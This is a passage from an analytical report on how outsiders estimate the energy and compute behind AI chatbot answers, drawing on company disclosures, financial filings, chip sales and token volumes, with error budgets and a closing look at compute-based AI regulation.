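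Mytton thinks the market-based method is reasonable for a global fleet but would like to see location-based figures too. Google publishes the emission factors for both methods, so readers can do the conversion themselves.

Readers can't do the same for water. Google's figure of five drops per prompt includes only water consumed at its data centres. *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that researchers put the real figure far higher once they count the water used by power plants. Mistral's figure of 45 millilitres includes upstream impacts, which probably explains much of the 170-fold difference between the two companies.

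Other critics object to per-prompt figures altogether. The Decoder calls Google's comparison with nine seconds of television "classic PR" because it draws attention away from the billions of prompts people send. Joshi (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* and points out that Google's electricity use rose from 31 to 43 terawatt-hours in 2025.

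These two sets of numbers don't contradict each other. At 0.24 Wh per prompt, 12 terawatt-hours would cover about 137 billion prompts a day for a year, or 17 a day for every person on Earth, so typical Gemini text prompts can't explain the increase. Nearly all of it must come from training, heavier prompts, Google's other AI products and its ordinary services, and the median prompt figure doesn't measure the energy used by any of these.

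Vahdat and colleagues at Google report that the company's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024. Vahdat and Dean state in a footnote that no independent third party has verified the per-prompt data.

### What would make a disclosure checkable

A few extra numbers would make these disclosures much more useful to outsiders.

| Added number | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|
| Mean energy per prompt | Multiply it by the number of prompts and compare the result with the company's total electricity use |
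| Mean tokens per prompt: new input, cached input and output, including hidden reasoning | Calculate energy per token and compare it with measurements on open models |
| Model name and month | Time the same model, look up its price, and see when the figure is out of date |

The company would also have to state its energy boundary, as Google did, and give these numbers separately for each major model unless one model served nearly all the prompts.

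Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per query implies a limit on the model's size, but that limit depends heavily on the token count. If an H100 draws 1,050 watts, as Epoch AI assumes, 0.34 Wh would run one chip for about 1.2 seconds. At its maximum 16-bit rate, the chip could perform about 1,150 trillion FLOP in that time. If the average query had 800 new input and output tokens, the model could have at most about 720 billion active parameters. With 8,000 tokens, the limit would be 72 billion. If the model was larger than the limit, then either the energy figure was too low or OpenAI used more efficient chips or lower-precision arithmetic.

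Companies might be reluctant to publish token counts because competitors could use them in the same calculation to narrow down a model's size. Anyone who knew the price of chip time could also estimate the provider's margin. At $2 per chip-hour, 1.2 chip-seconds cost about 0.07 cents, which a competitor could compare with the list price of the same number of tokens.

Mistral has proposed that regulators could require companies to report the total impact of training a model and the added impact of each use. It would leave the ratio of inference to life-cycle impacts optional, although that ratio would answer Willison's complaint. Mistral published a response length without obvious harm, but it had less to lose than Google or OpenAI would, because anyone can already download Mistral Large 2 and count its parameters.

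## Totals from financial filings, chip counts and token volumes

When a company doesn't publish its mean energy or cost per prompt, outsiders can try to work it out from the company's totals. This *top-down* method starts with everything the company spent on computing in some period, subtracts training and research, and divides the rest by the tokens or queries it served:

average serving cost = (total compute spending − training, research and other uses) ÷ tokens served

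An estimate based on totals includes idle chips, hidden reasoning and long agent sessions, which an estimate for a single query can miss. But outsiders usually know only the total.

### Anthropic's registration statement

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year was $8.945 billion, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amendment a week later added the third quarter, when the expense rose to $9.863 billion, according to the research firm Sacra. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.956 billion for that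 quarter.

Tully (2026) adds in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times compute spending, which is enough to separate the figures for the first two quarters.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents |
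| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents |

The last column shows the most Anthropic could have spent, on average, on serving customers per dollar of revenue. This is an upper limit because customers can't have used more compute than Anthropic paid for, and stating it per dollar means no token count is needed. The totals don't set a lower limit, because they would be the same if Anthropic had spent 5 cents per dollar of revenue on serving and the rest of its compute budget on research.

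The accounts also give a rough split between the cost of serving customers and the cost of research and development. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the first-half *cost of revenue*, the accounting line for what it costs to deliver a product, at $2.4 billion. Kahn describes another $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. That description can't be quite right, because the two lines add up to $12.1 billion and total compute expense was only $8.9 billion. At least $3.2 billion must have gone on something else, most likely salaries and stock awards.

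If Anthropic's entire $2.4 billion cost of revenue went on chips, serving customers took 27% of its compute spending and 15% of its revenue. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives the corresponding gross margin of 85%. The 27% could be too high, because cost of revenue often includes payment fees and support staff, or too low, because some companies count the cost of serving free users as marketing.

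The share of revenue spent on serving has fallen quickly. Cost of revenue rose 135% in a year while revenue rose fourteenfold, so a year earlier serving had taken about 88 cents of each dollar. An outsider who assumed a constant margin would have misestimated serving costs by a factor of six.

Outsiders had estimated Anthropic's 2025 compute spending fairly well before the filing. Epoch AI used press reports to put it at $6.8 billion, with $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference. Sacra gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months. Fourth-quarter revenue was about $2.0 billion, which implies another $2.8 billion of compute spending at the revenue-to-compute ratio of 0.69 that Tully reports, for a total of $7.2 billion. Epoch's inference figure is less certain than its total because Epoch derived it from a reported gross margin of 40%.

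Even an exact split between customers and research wouldn't isolate inference, because accountants would normally count some inference as research. This includes the huge numbers of answers that models generate during reinforcement learning and testing, as well as the company's own staff using models to write code.

The interim accounts in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) are unaudited, and its cover carries the standard warning that the SEC has not vouched for its accuracy. But investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so these totals are better evidence than a number in a blog post.

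### From dollars to chips and power

Spending is an imperfect guide to chip time. About $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute came from short-term commitments, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year ones. If short-term compute cost twice as much per chip-hour and the second quarter included none, chip time rose by only a third between the two quarters, while spending rose 78%.

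Estimates also depend on the type of chip, because each has its own price and power draw. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that assigns Anthropic's work to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, but outsiders don't know the mix.

Spending can still be roughly converted into power. If a chip costs $3 an hour and draws 1,500 watts, each dollar corresponds to 500 Wh. At that rate, Anthropic's first-half spending would have covered 4.5 terawatt-hours, or a steady 1.0 gigawatts, and the $2.4 billion for serving customers would have covered about 280 megawatts. The 1.0-gigawatt estimate could range from 0.4 to 2.1 gigawatts under late-2026 chip costs, which vary from rented B200s to owned GB200s.

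Contracts are a poor substitute for spending when estimating current compute, because they cover future capacity. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom, about ten times the power Anthropic's first-half spending implies. The $895.4 billion in commitments that Rijo reports also includes contracts that start years from now and last up to two decades.

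The filing can make price-based estimates much tighter. A 500-token answer from Claude Fable 5.2 costs 2 cents at list price, which buys up to 10 Wh at 500 Wh per dollar. At Anthropic's average first-half margin, the answer would cost 0.3 cents to serve, enough for about 1.5 Wh. Unlike the 10 Wh ceiling, this is an estimate, because Fable 5.2 came out after the period the margin covers and margins can differ widely between models.

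Anthropic's expense is unusually easy to interpret because the company rents nearly all its chips. Tully notes that it made only $482 million of capital investments in the first half. A company that buys chips spreads their cost over several years, so its annual expense depends partly on how long it expects them to last. Anthropic is moving towards owning chips with a programme to equip its own data centres, so its future accounts may reflect the chip time it used less directly.

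### OpenAI's leaked accounts

OpenAI had not published an equivalent filing by late 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its share sale in 2027. The nearest substitute is the audited accounts that leaked in June 2026. Zitron reports the figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and says the *Financial Times* verified the documents.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
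|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |

According to TechSpot, the increase in cost of revenue probably reflects rising inference costs. OpenAI's margin in 2025 was 43%, about half of Anthropic's in early 2026. But Anthropic's margin was about 12% in early 2025, so the different dates could explain much of the gap.

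The accounts also break down OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main cloud provider in those years, by purpose. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development, $6.05 billion as cost of revenue, $0.53 billion for sales and marketing, and $0.04 billion for administration. These payments reflect compute spending more closely than the totals in the table, which also include salaries. But the $6.05 billion may include costs other than chips, such as a share of revenue owed to Microsoft under the companies' partnership.

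### Checking a per-message figure against the total

Outsiders can multiply the energy used per message by the number of messages to get a total to compare with these payments. At 0.3 Wh each, a billion messages a day use 300 megawatt-hours a day, or a steady 12.5 megawatts. A more realistic figure for ChatGPT in mid-2025 is 2.5 billion messages a day, which would use about 31 megawatts.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have paid for far more than that. The last two rows of this table show the payments converted to energy at 500 Wh per dollar.

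| Calculation | Steady power |
|---|---|
| 1 billion messages a day at 0.3 Wh | 12.5 MW |
| 2.5 billion messages a day at 0.3 Wh | 31 MW |
| 2.5 billion a day, with Oviedo and colleagues' totals if a tenth are long | 177 MW |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for cost of revenue, 2025 | 345 MW |
| All OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, 2025 | 980 MW |

Research accounts for about 600 of the 980 megawatts, which is most of the gap. The 345 megawatts for the cost of revenue is still eleven times the 31 megawatts for messages. Dividing the 345 megawatts among the messages gives 3.3 Wh each, about ten times Altman's 0.34 Wh.

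Long answers could close much of that gap. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion queries would use 1.7 gigawatt-hours if a tenth of them were long. At 2.5 billion queries a day, that averages 177 megawatts, about half of what the payments would have covered. OpenAI also uses chips for images, video, coding agents and business customers' API requests, none of which appear in the count of ChatGPT messages.

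The conversion could also be wrong. If OpenAI paid $6 per chip-hour instead of $3, the 345-megawatt estimate would halve. The chips also draw less than 1,500 watts on average, which lowers the estimate, but a long contract at a low price would raise it.

OpenAI's spending is therefore compatible with 0.3 Wh per typical message, but also with a figure several times higher. The check is better at ruling out extreme claims, such as the 1.9 gigawatts that some of the GPT-5 coverage implied for ChatGPT. That is nearly twice the power that all of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, including those for research, would have covered at this rate.

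### How many tokens the world's chips could produce

The same kind of calculation can be done for the whole world. In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI multiplied its estimate for one rack by the number of racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 27,000 with GB200 chips and 21,000 with the newer GB300. These racks hold 3.4 million chips, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity measured in FLOP/s. Epoch assumed that every rack served Kimi K2.6 and that each user received at least 35 tokens a second.

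| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output together |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Most of the range from 500 million to 20 billion comes from counting only output tokens. The last column also counts input tokens and varies by less than a factor of three. Longer requests still reduce the total because they need more attention computation and larger caches.

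Epoch chose the shortest of these request sizes because it is common in benchmarks and close to the average in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Inputs in that data averaged about 6,000 tokens and outputs about 800. The middle size represents typical coding-agent requests.

Actual output must be lower than these totals, because many of the chips are training models, not yet installed, or idle when demand is low. SemiAnalysis' measurements of Kimi also imply that each rack produces about a quarter of the output that Epoch's calibrated model predicts. However, the totals would be higher if Epoch included the other 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, which includes older Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs.

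### How many tokens people use

Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, a figure that very likely includes both input and output. At eight input tokens for each output token, Epoch estimates that Google generates about 130 million output tokens a second. The newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second.

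Epoch concludes that Blackwell chips could serve all 5 billion tokens with a model like Kimi K2.6, at least for short and medium requests. Epoch seems to treat all of these tokens as output. If the count includes input, as Google's probably does, the last column of the table is the fair comparison, and the chips could serve all of the tokens even at the longest request size.

On that comparison, worldwide use is about 3% of the 180 billion tokens a second that the chips could process with short requests. Much of the gap would be explained if real racks produce a quarter of what Epoch's model predicts and about a quarter of them serve customers, as Anthropic's accounts suggest for its own spending. Capacity would then fall to 11 billion tokens a second, and use would be 44% of it. Night-time lulls and larger models could account for much of the rest. These adjustments are illustrative, but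 they show that token counts can be low even when chips are scarce.

Google's token volume is also small compared with its electricity use. Running Kimi K2.6 on GB200 racks at the measured 50 tokens a second per user takes about 40 Wh per million tokens, counting input and output together. At that rate, Google would need about 170 megawatts to serve all its tokens, or about 3.5% of the 4.9 gigawatts it averaged in 2025 (43 terawatt-hours over the year). Many of its tokens probably come from much smaller models that write search summaries, which would make the true share even lower.

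Epoch's other approach to demand starts from the heaviest users, software engineers:

| | Meta | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Reported use | 60 trillion tokens in a month across 85,000 employees | Up to $300 of tokens a day for some engineers |
| Output tokens per person per day | About 1 million | 5 million at Claude Opus 4.7 prices, 25 million at Kimi K2.6 prices |

The world has about 30 million software engineers (estimates range from 20 to 50 million), and 47% of the developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If all the daily users went through as many tokens per person as Meta's employees or Apple's engineers, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

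The upper figure is closer to a limit than a forecast because it assumes that everyone spends, on average, Apple's maximum allowance at Kimi's low prices. At Claude's prices, the same allowance would buy about 800 million tokens a second.

Epoch argues that Blackwell chips would struggle to meet this demand if every request had 128,000 input tokens. But it calculated the demand using 25,000 input tokens for each 1,000 output tokens. If Meta's employees sent requests with 128,000 input tokens, their 60 trillion tokens would include about a fifth as much output as Epoch assumed. At that rate, all the daily users together would need about 30 million output tokens a second, well below the 500 million the chips could supply.

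The argument for a coming shortage depends more on growth. Epoch estimates that token supply for a fixed model grows 3.4-fold a year, while the token counts from Google and Exponential View have grown about tenfold a year. At those rates, demand would use up a tenfold surplus in a little over two years. Epoch cautions that nobody outside the companies knows whether large or small models account for most of the growth. This matters because a company that moves its search summaries to a model a tenth of the size can serve ten times as many tokens with about the same computation.

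### Chip sales, permits and satellite images

Chip sales are among the more reliable numbers in this method. Epoch gives no error ranges for its counts of 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, but even a 20% error would be much smaller than the fourfold gap between its model and the measured output of a rack. At SemiAnalysis' figure of 1.87 kilowatts per GB200, the 3.4 million chips would need about 6.4 gigawatts, or more if the GB300 draws more power. Data centres with less total power couldn't run all the chips at full load, so their power supply is a separate check on how many are in use.

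Outsiders can estimate a data centre's power capacity from satellite images and permits. The images show when a building goes up and how much cooling equipment stands beside it, and permits can give the size of its generators or grid connection. This evidence usually indicates the most power the site could use. Its actual draw may be much lower, especially while the operator is still installing chips.

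A 100-megawatt site could hold about 53,000 GB200 chips at 1.87 kilowatts each. The number would differ for older chips, because an H100 needs less power but also does less work. A 100-megawatt site that only answered chat messages at 0.3 Wh each could handle 8 billion a day. Site power is therefore a very loose limit on the energy per message, but a useful limit on the total for a company that uses only a few known sites.

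Matching data centres to the companies that use them is getting harder. Anthropic rents chips in SpaceX's Colossus data centres, which SpaceX's AI business could also use. An outsider who attributed all of Colossus to SpaceX's Grok models would overestimate the compute behind Grok and miss part of Anthropic's. Because Anthropic's software assigns work across several clouds, a site might train a model one week and serve customers the next, and overhead images would not show the change.

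## Where the kinds of evidence agree, and how large the errors are

Outsiders have applied nearly all of these methods to a short text answer from a chatbot. The last two rows of the table are rougher estimates based on price and spending.

| Source and date | Method | Model | Output tokens | Energy boundary | Wh per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries, 2023 | Number of servers | ChatGPT | 2,000 | Servers only | 2.9 |
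| Epoch AI, February 2025 | Model size | GPT-4o | 500 | Server and building | 0.3 |
| Jegham and colleagues, 2025 | Response time | GPT-4o | 300 | Server and building | 0.42 |
| Altman, June 2025 | Company statement | ChatGPT, model not given | Not given | Not given | 0.34 |
| Google, August 2025 | Company's own meters | Several Gemini models | Not given | Chips, hosts, idle machines, building | 0.24 (median) |
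| Oviedo and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmarks of open models | Three open models | 300 (median) | Server and building | 0.31 (median) |
| ML.ENERGY, 2025 | Measurement | Llama 3.1 405B | 367 (mean) | Chips only | 0.21 (median) |
| Price ceiling, early 2025 | List price and chip rental | GPT-4o | 500 | Server and building | At most 3.75 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, 2025 | Financial totals | Everything OpenAI served | Unknown | All chip time paid for | 3.3 per ChatGPT message |

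Five of these figures, for GPT-4o, ChatGPT, Gemini and the open models used as stand-ins, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The last two rows don't contradict them, because a price gives only an upper limit on energy, and OpenAI's payments also covered images, coding agents and business customers.

### How much the agreement is worth

Some of the agreement is real confirmation. Epoch AI published its 0.3 Wh estimate four months before Altman's figure and six months before Google's, so Epoch can't have fitted it to either.

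The three outside estimates are less independent of one another. All of them start from an Nvidia server with eight H100s and a maximum power draw of 10.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI and Oviedo et al. also assume that GPT-4o has a few hundred billion parameters, which OpenAI has never confirmed.

The three estimates of energy per answer differ by a factor of 1.4, but they are for answers of different lengths, which hides some of the disagreement. Per thousand output tokens, Epoch's estimate is 0.6 Wh, Oviedo and colleagues' is 1.0 Wh and Jegham and colleagues' is 1.4 Wh, so the highest is 2.3 times the lowest.

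Researchers also had some freedom in choosing inputs. Jegham and colleagues would have got 0.24 Wh had they assumed 16 requests per server, and 0.76 Wh had they assumed four. Once an estimate of 0.3 Wh had been published, a researcher who got 3 Wh had more reason to recheck the assumptions than one who got 0.4 Wh. Agreement with an already published figure is therefore weaker evidence, though there is no sign that anyone deliberately tuned an estimate.

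Oviedo and colleagues count a published figure as consistent with theirs if it falls within their interquartile range of 0.16 to 0.60 Wh, which is an easy test to pass. CLEER's agreement with the disclosures is even weaker evidence, because Sustainable AI Group calibrates its estimates to those disclosures.

Two earlier figures agreed about as closely, but both were misleading. De Vries's figure of 2.9 Wh for ChatGPT was close to a measurement of about 4 Wh for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. But as Epoch AI points out, the BLOOM test ran on a lightly used research cluster without batching. De Vries's figure was high mainly because it assumed very long answers. The two errors had different causes and were similar in size by coincidence.

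Two teams, ML.ENERGY and Caravaca et al., measured open models separately and got similar results. Once Oviedo et al. adjust for number format, both teams' figures for Llama 3.1 405B are 0.21 Wh. For the 70-billion-parameter version, they are 0.04 and 0.05 Wh. Measuring a known model on known hardware therefore seems to add little error. Most of the uncertainty about GPT or Claude comes from not knowing the model, the chips or the batch size.

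### Where the methods disagree

Energy estimates for reasoning models differ mostly because of hidden tokens. Jegham and colleagues estimated 7.03 Wh for an o3 answer with 300 visible tokens, or 23 Wh per thousand visible tokens. Oviedo and colleagues' long queries use 0.8 Wh per thousand tokens. But if o3 used as much energy per token as Jegham and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o, 7.03 Wh would cover about 5,000 tokens, nearly all of them hidden. Oviedo and colleagues' long queries also have a median of 5,000 tokens, and use 3.91 Wh. Counting hidden tokens could therefore reduce the difference from 30-fold to less than twofold.

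A reasoning model doesn't always need much more energy than an ordinary one. In Epoch AI's small test, o3-mini wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, but OpenAI charged 44% as much per token for it, so each answer cost about 1.1 times as much. If energy followed price, the two models would use almost the same amount per answer.

For long inputs, the results depend on how the method accounts for prefill (reading the input). Epoch estimates 2.5 Wh for a 10,000-token document and a 500-token answer, with about 2.2 Wh of that used to read the document. In Jegham and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, reading adds almost no energy. Their figure rises from 1.21 Wh for 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens to 1.79 Wh for 10,000 input and 1,500 output tokens, and the longer answer alone would explain that increase.

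The estimates differ because Epoch counts arithmetic, whereas Jegham and colleagues count seconds and assign each request an eighth of the server. Their method therefore counts half a second of prefill that occupies the whole server the same as half a second of shared decoding. Counting arithmetic is safer here, unless the provider has already cached the document.

For agents, the most important assumption is how much energy a cached token takes. In Hausfather's records, raising that figure from 1% to 25% of the energy of a new input token increases the total energy for all input about sixfold.

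### An error budget

The basic formula multiplies tokens, active parameters and power, then divides by utilisation. Suppose an outsider is 90% sure of active parameters and tokens to within a factor of 2 each, utilisation to within a factor of 3, and power to within a factor of 1.3. Suppose also that the errors are independent and *log-normal*, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve and doubling is as likely as halving.

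Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so the errors combine as the square root of a sum of squares:

√(ln² 2 + ln² 2 + ln² 3 + ln² 1.3) = √(0.48 + 0.48 + 1.21 + 0.07) ≈ 1.50

Since e^1.50 is about 4.5, the outsider knows the product of the four inputs within a factor of 4.5, so an estimate of 0.3 Wh has a 90% range of 0.07 to 1.3 Wh. Multiplying the four error factors would give 15.6, but the error would be that large only if every input were at its limit in the same direction.

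The next table shows how much the outsider would gain by learning some of the inputs exactly.

| Learned exactly | Remaining factor | 90% range around 0.3 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 0.07–1.3 |
| Power | 4.4 | 0.07–1.3 |
| Active parameters | 3.8 | 0.08–1.1 |
| Tokens | 3.8 | 0.08–1.1 |
| Utilisation | 2.8 | 0.11–0.8 |
| Tokens and utilisation | 2.1 | 0.14–0.6 |
| Everything except utilisation | 3.0 | 0.10–0.9 |

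Disclosing only the power draw of a company's servers would barely improve the estimate. Publishing the number of tokens each chip processes per second would help much more, because utilisation contributes over half of the combined variance.

A factor of 2 for active parameters is optimistic for the newest models. Li's 90% range for GPT-5.5's total parameters is a factor of about 3.2 either way, and the ratio of total to active parameters could plausibly be from 4 to 27. Treating that ratio as another 90% range and combining it with Li's gives a factor of about 4.5 for active parameters alone. The energy estimate is then accurate only to within a factor of about 7.

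The weakest assumption is that the errors are independent. If a model is larger than assumed, its weights leave less memory for users' caches, so utilisation may also be lower than assumed. A correlation of 0.5 between those two errors raises the overall error factor from 4.5 to 5.6. If every pair of errors has that correlation, the factor rises to about 9.

Errors can also cancel. An outsider who infers a model's size from its price has to assume a utilisation rate. If they assume too high a rate, they will overestimate the model's size, but their energy estimate may still be about right. A correlation of 0.5 in the direction that makes errors cancel lowers the factor to 3.4.

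Errors in the same direction compound. If an outsider errs by 20% towards higher energy on each of the four inputs, the result will be about twice the true value. Averaging several estimates with the same bias won't remove the error.

The agreement on GPT-4o is little reason to narrow the budget. The three estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of each other, which would happen only about 4% of the time if they were independent and had errors as large as the budget gives. But they differ by a factor of 2.3 per token. Without the uncertainty about tokens, the error factor is 3.8, and three independent estimates would fall within a factor of 2.3 of each other about a quarter of the time.

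### A check from training compute

Outsiders rarely learn how large their errors are. In December 2026, Anthropic provided a partial check on their estimates of training compute, but not of inference compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's *pretraining loss* over time, a measure of how well its models predict text before later stages of training. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan also wrote that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, had disclosed this the same day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said some took considerably less.

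This contradicts little in Epoch AI's prominent public list. Epoch estimates 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.0 × 10²⁵ for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released all four before 2026, and only the Opus 4 estimate is above 10²⁶. Epoch labels it "speculative", which *Data on AI Models* defines as accurate within a factor of 30.

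Anthropic had already made a similar correction in March 2025. It told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Some guesses on the forum LessWrong were much higher. Vladimir Nesov guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 series. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* put Mythos, a larger Anthropic model, at about 10²⁷ FLOP, based on 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% utilisation. The Mythos guess may still be right, since Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its 2026 models.

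In response, Nesov revised the Opus estimate in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token of training text. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

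Nesov's estimate of inference compute hardly changed, however, because Nesov also lowered the assumed utilisation from 60–70% to about 40% to keep serving costs consistent with estimates of Anthropic's profit margin. Chip time per token depends on active parameters divided by utilisation. That ratio went from 650 ÷ 0.65 = 1,000 to 450 ÷ 0.4 = 1,125, so the implied chip time per token rose by about 12% even though the training estimate fell by a factor of four.

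Anthropic's statement therefore doesn't show that estimates of Claude's inference compute are too high. Training may have taken less compute because it used less text, which doesn't change the FLOP the model needs per answer. Nesov also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably make some releases by training an existing model further instead of starting from scratch. In that case, training compute rises from one version to the next while FLOP per output token stays the same.

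The statement limits how large these models can be. With at least 60 training tokens per parameter, a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP can have at most about 530 billion active parameters, and with 120 the limit is about 370 billion. Nesov thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably fall below 10²⁶. If so, the price-based estimate of 46 trillion total parameters for Opus 4.6 looks far too high, because the model would need nearly 90 total parameters for every active one, compared with 27 for Kimi K3.

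Outside estimates of training compute may tend to be too high because better algorithms make a model look as if it used more compute. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known training compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and five of the seven were too high. Estimates of inference compute based on how capable a model seems could be too high for the same reason.

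### Absolute values, rankings and trends

An absolute estimate for one model is subject to the full error in the error budget. Ranking two models can be easier because some of the errors cancel.

Suppose an outsider estimates that one model uses twice as much energy per answer as another. If each estimate has an independent error factor of 4.5, there is about a 70% chance that the first model actually uses more. If the same company serves both models on the same chips at similar utilisation, and the outsider has counted the tokens, only the error in estimating active parameters remains. The chance of a correct ranking then rises to 88%. To be 95% sure of the ranking, the outsider would need an estimated ratio of about 8 in the first case and 2.7 in the second.

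The weak point is the assumption of similar utilisation. The ranking could reverse if a company serves its lighter models in much smaller batches.

Estimates can show a trend reliably only if their error stays roughly constant over time, which is true of few outside methods. If an outsider kept assuming H100s at 10% utilisation, the estimate would miss every saving from newer chips and better software. In Oviedo and colleagues' cautious example, such savings reduce energy per answer to about an eighth, so the estimate could gradually become about eight times too high for a model of unchanged size. Comparing figures from different teams is riskier still. Most of the apparent fall from 3 to 0.3 Wh, for example, came from assuming shorter answers.

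A better test would run the same prompts each year and measure new open models on current hardware. This would show whether open models were becoming more efficient, but it would provide less evidence about closed models, whose size and batching could change without notice.

### What no outside method sees

Routing, in which a company sends different messages to different models, is hard to detect from outside. ChatGPT already ran on several models in early 2025, and Epoch AI thought GPT-4o mini might be more popular than GPT-4o. If two-thirds of messages went to a model that used a tenth as much energy, the average would be 0.12 Wh per message instead of 0.3 Wh. Timing GPT-4o through the developer interface would not reveal this mix.

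Guessing the wrong number format also causes errors, which could be larger for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips than for H100s. Going from 16 to 8 bits doubles an H100's maximum rate, but according to Nesov's comment in *backslashN's Shortform*, it multiplies a Rubin chip's by 4.4.

Custom chips are hard to compare even when their specifications are public. The comment on *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that 300 megawatts can run either 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips or 200,000 H100s, and that both groups have about the same maximum 8-bit computing speed. Their specifications therefore make them about equally efficient, but the energy a Claude answer takes on each depends on how well Anthropic's software uses the chips, which outsiders can't measure.

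A lab's internal use may be the largest gap in the evidence, because outsiders can't buy or time answers from a model that only employees can use. Anthropic has at least one such model, since Faisal reports that the lowest point on its loss curve is for its most capable internally deployed model rather than a released product.

Estimates of a lab's total compute include some of this use but don't separate it out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute the largest developers use for research, training and inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the five developers covered: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business. But research and inference overlap, for example when a lab's own staff use its models to write code.

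In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies record the chip-hours of every workload and label each workload as research, external inference, internal inference or monitoring. Outsiders can't infer those labels from prices, response times or satellite images, because the same model on the same chips could be answering a customer one minute and an employee the next.

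## How accurate an estimate compute rules would need

Most rules for advanced AI apply only above a certain amount of training computation. Developers can calculate this single number before training starts, and few companies can afford a very large run. A threshold therefore lets governments regulate the few potentially dangerous systems and leave the rest alone, as Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*.

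Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and this brings extra duties. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until the government revoked the order. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares these two with the UK's looser, non-statutory approach and finds that none of the three attaches a duty to inference.

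Training is easier to regulate because it has an end and one responsible developer. Inference goes on for as long as people use a model, and the amount depends on what they ask of it. Under the AI Act's preamble, however, training compute includes the inference a developer uses to generate synthetic data before release. Generating a trillion tokens of training text with a model that has 100 billion active parameters would add about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of the EU threshold.

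Regulators rely on companies to report their own training compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check the figures. Outside estimates are often too rough to check them either. For example, Epoch AI's error range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10²⁴ to 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which includes both the EU and the US thresholds.

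### Which laws and bills cover inference

The AI Act's documentation duties come closest to covering inference compute. Article 53 and Annex XI require providers of general-purpose models to record a model's energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know this figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. Providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

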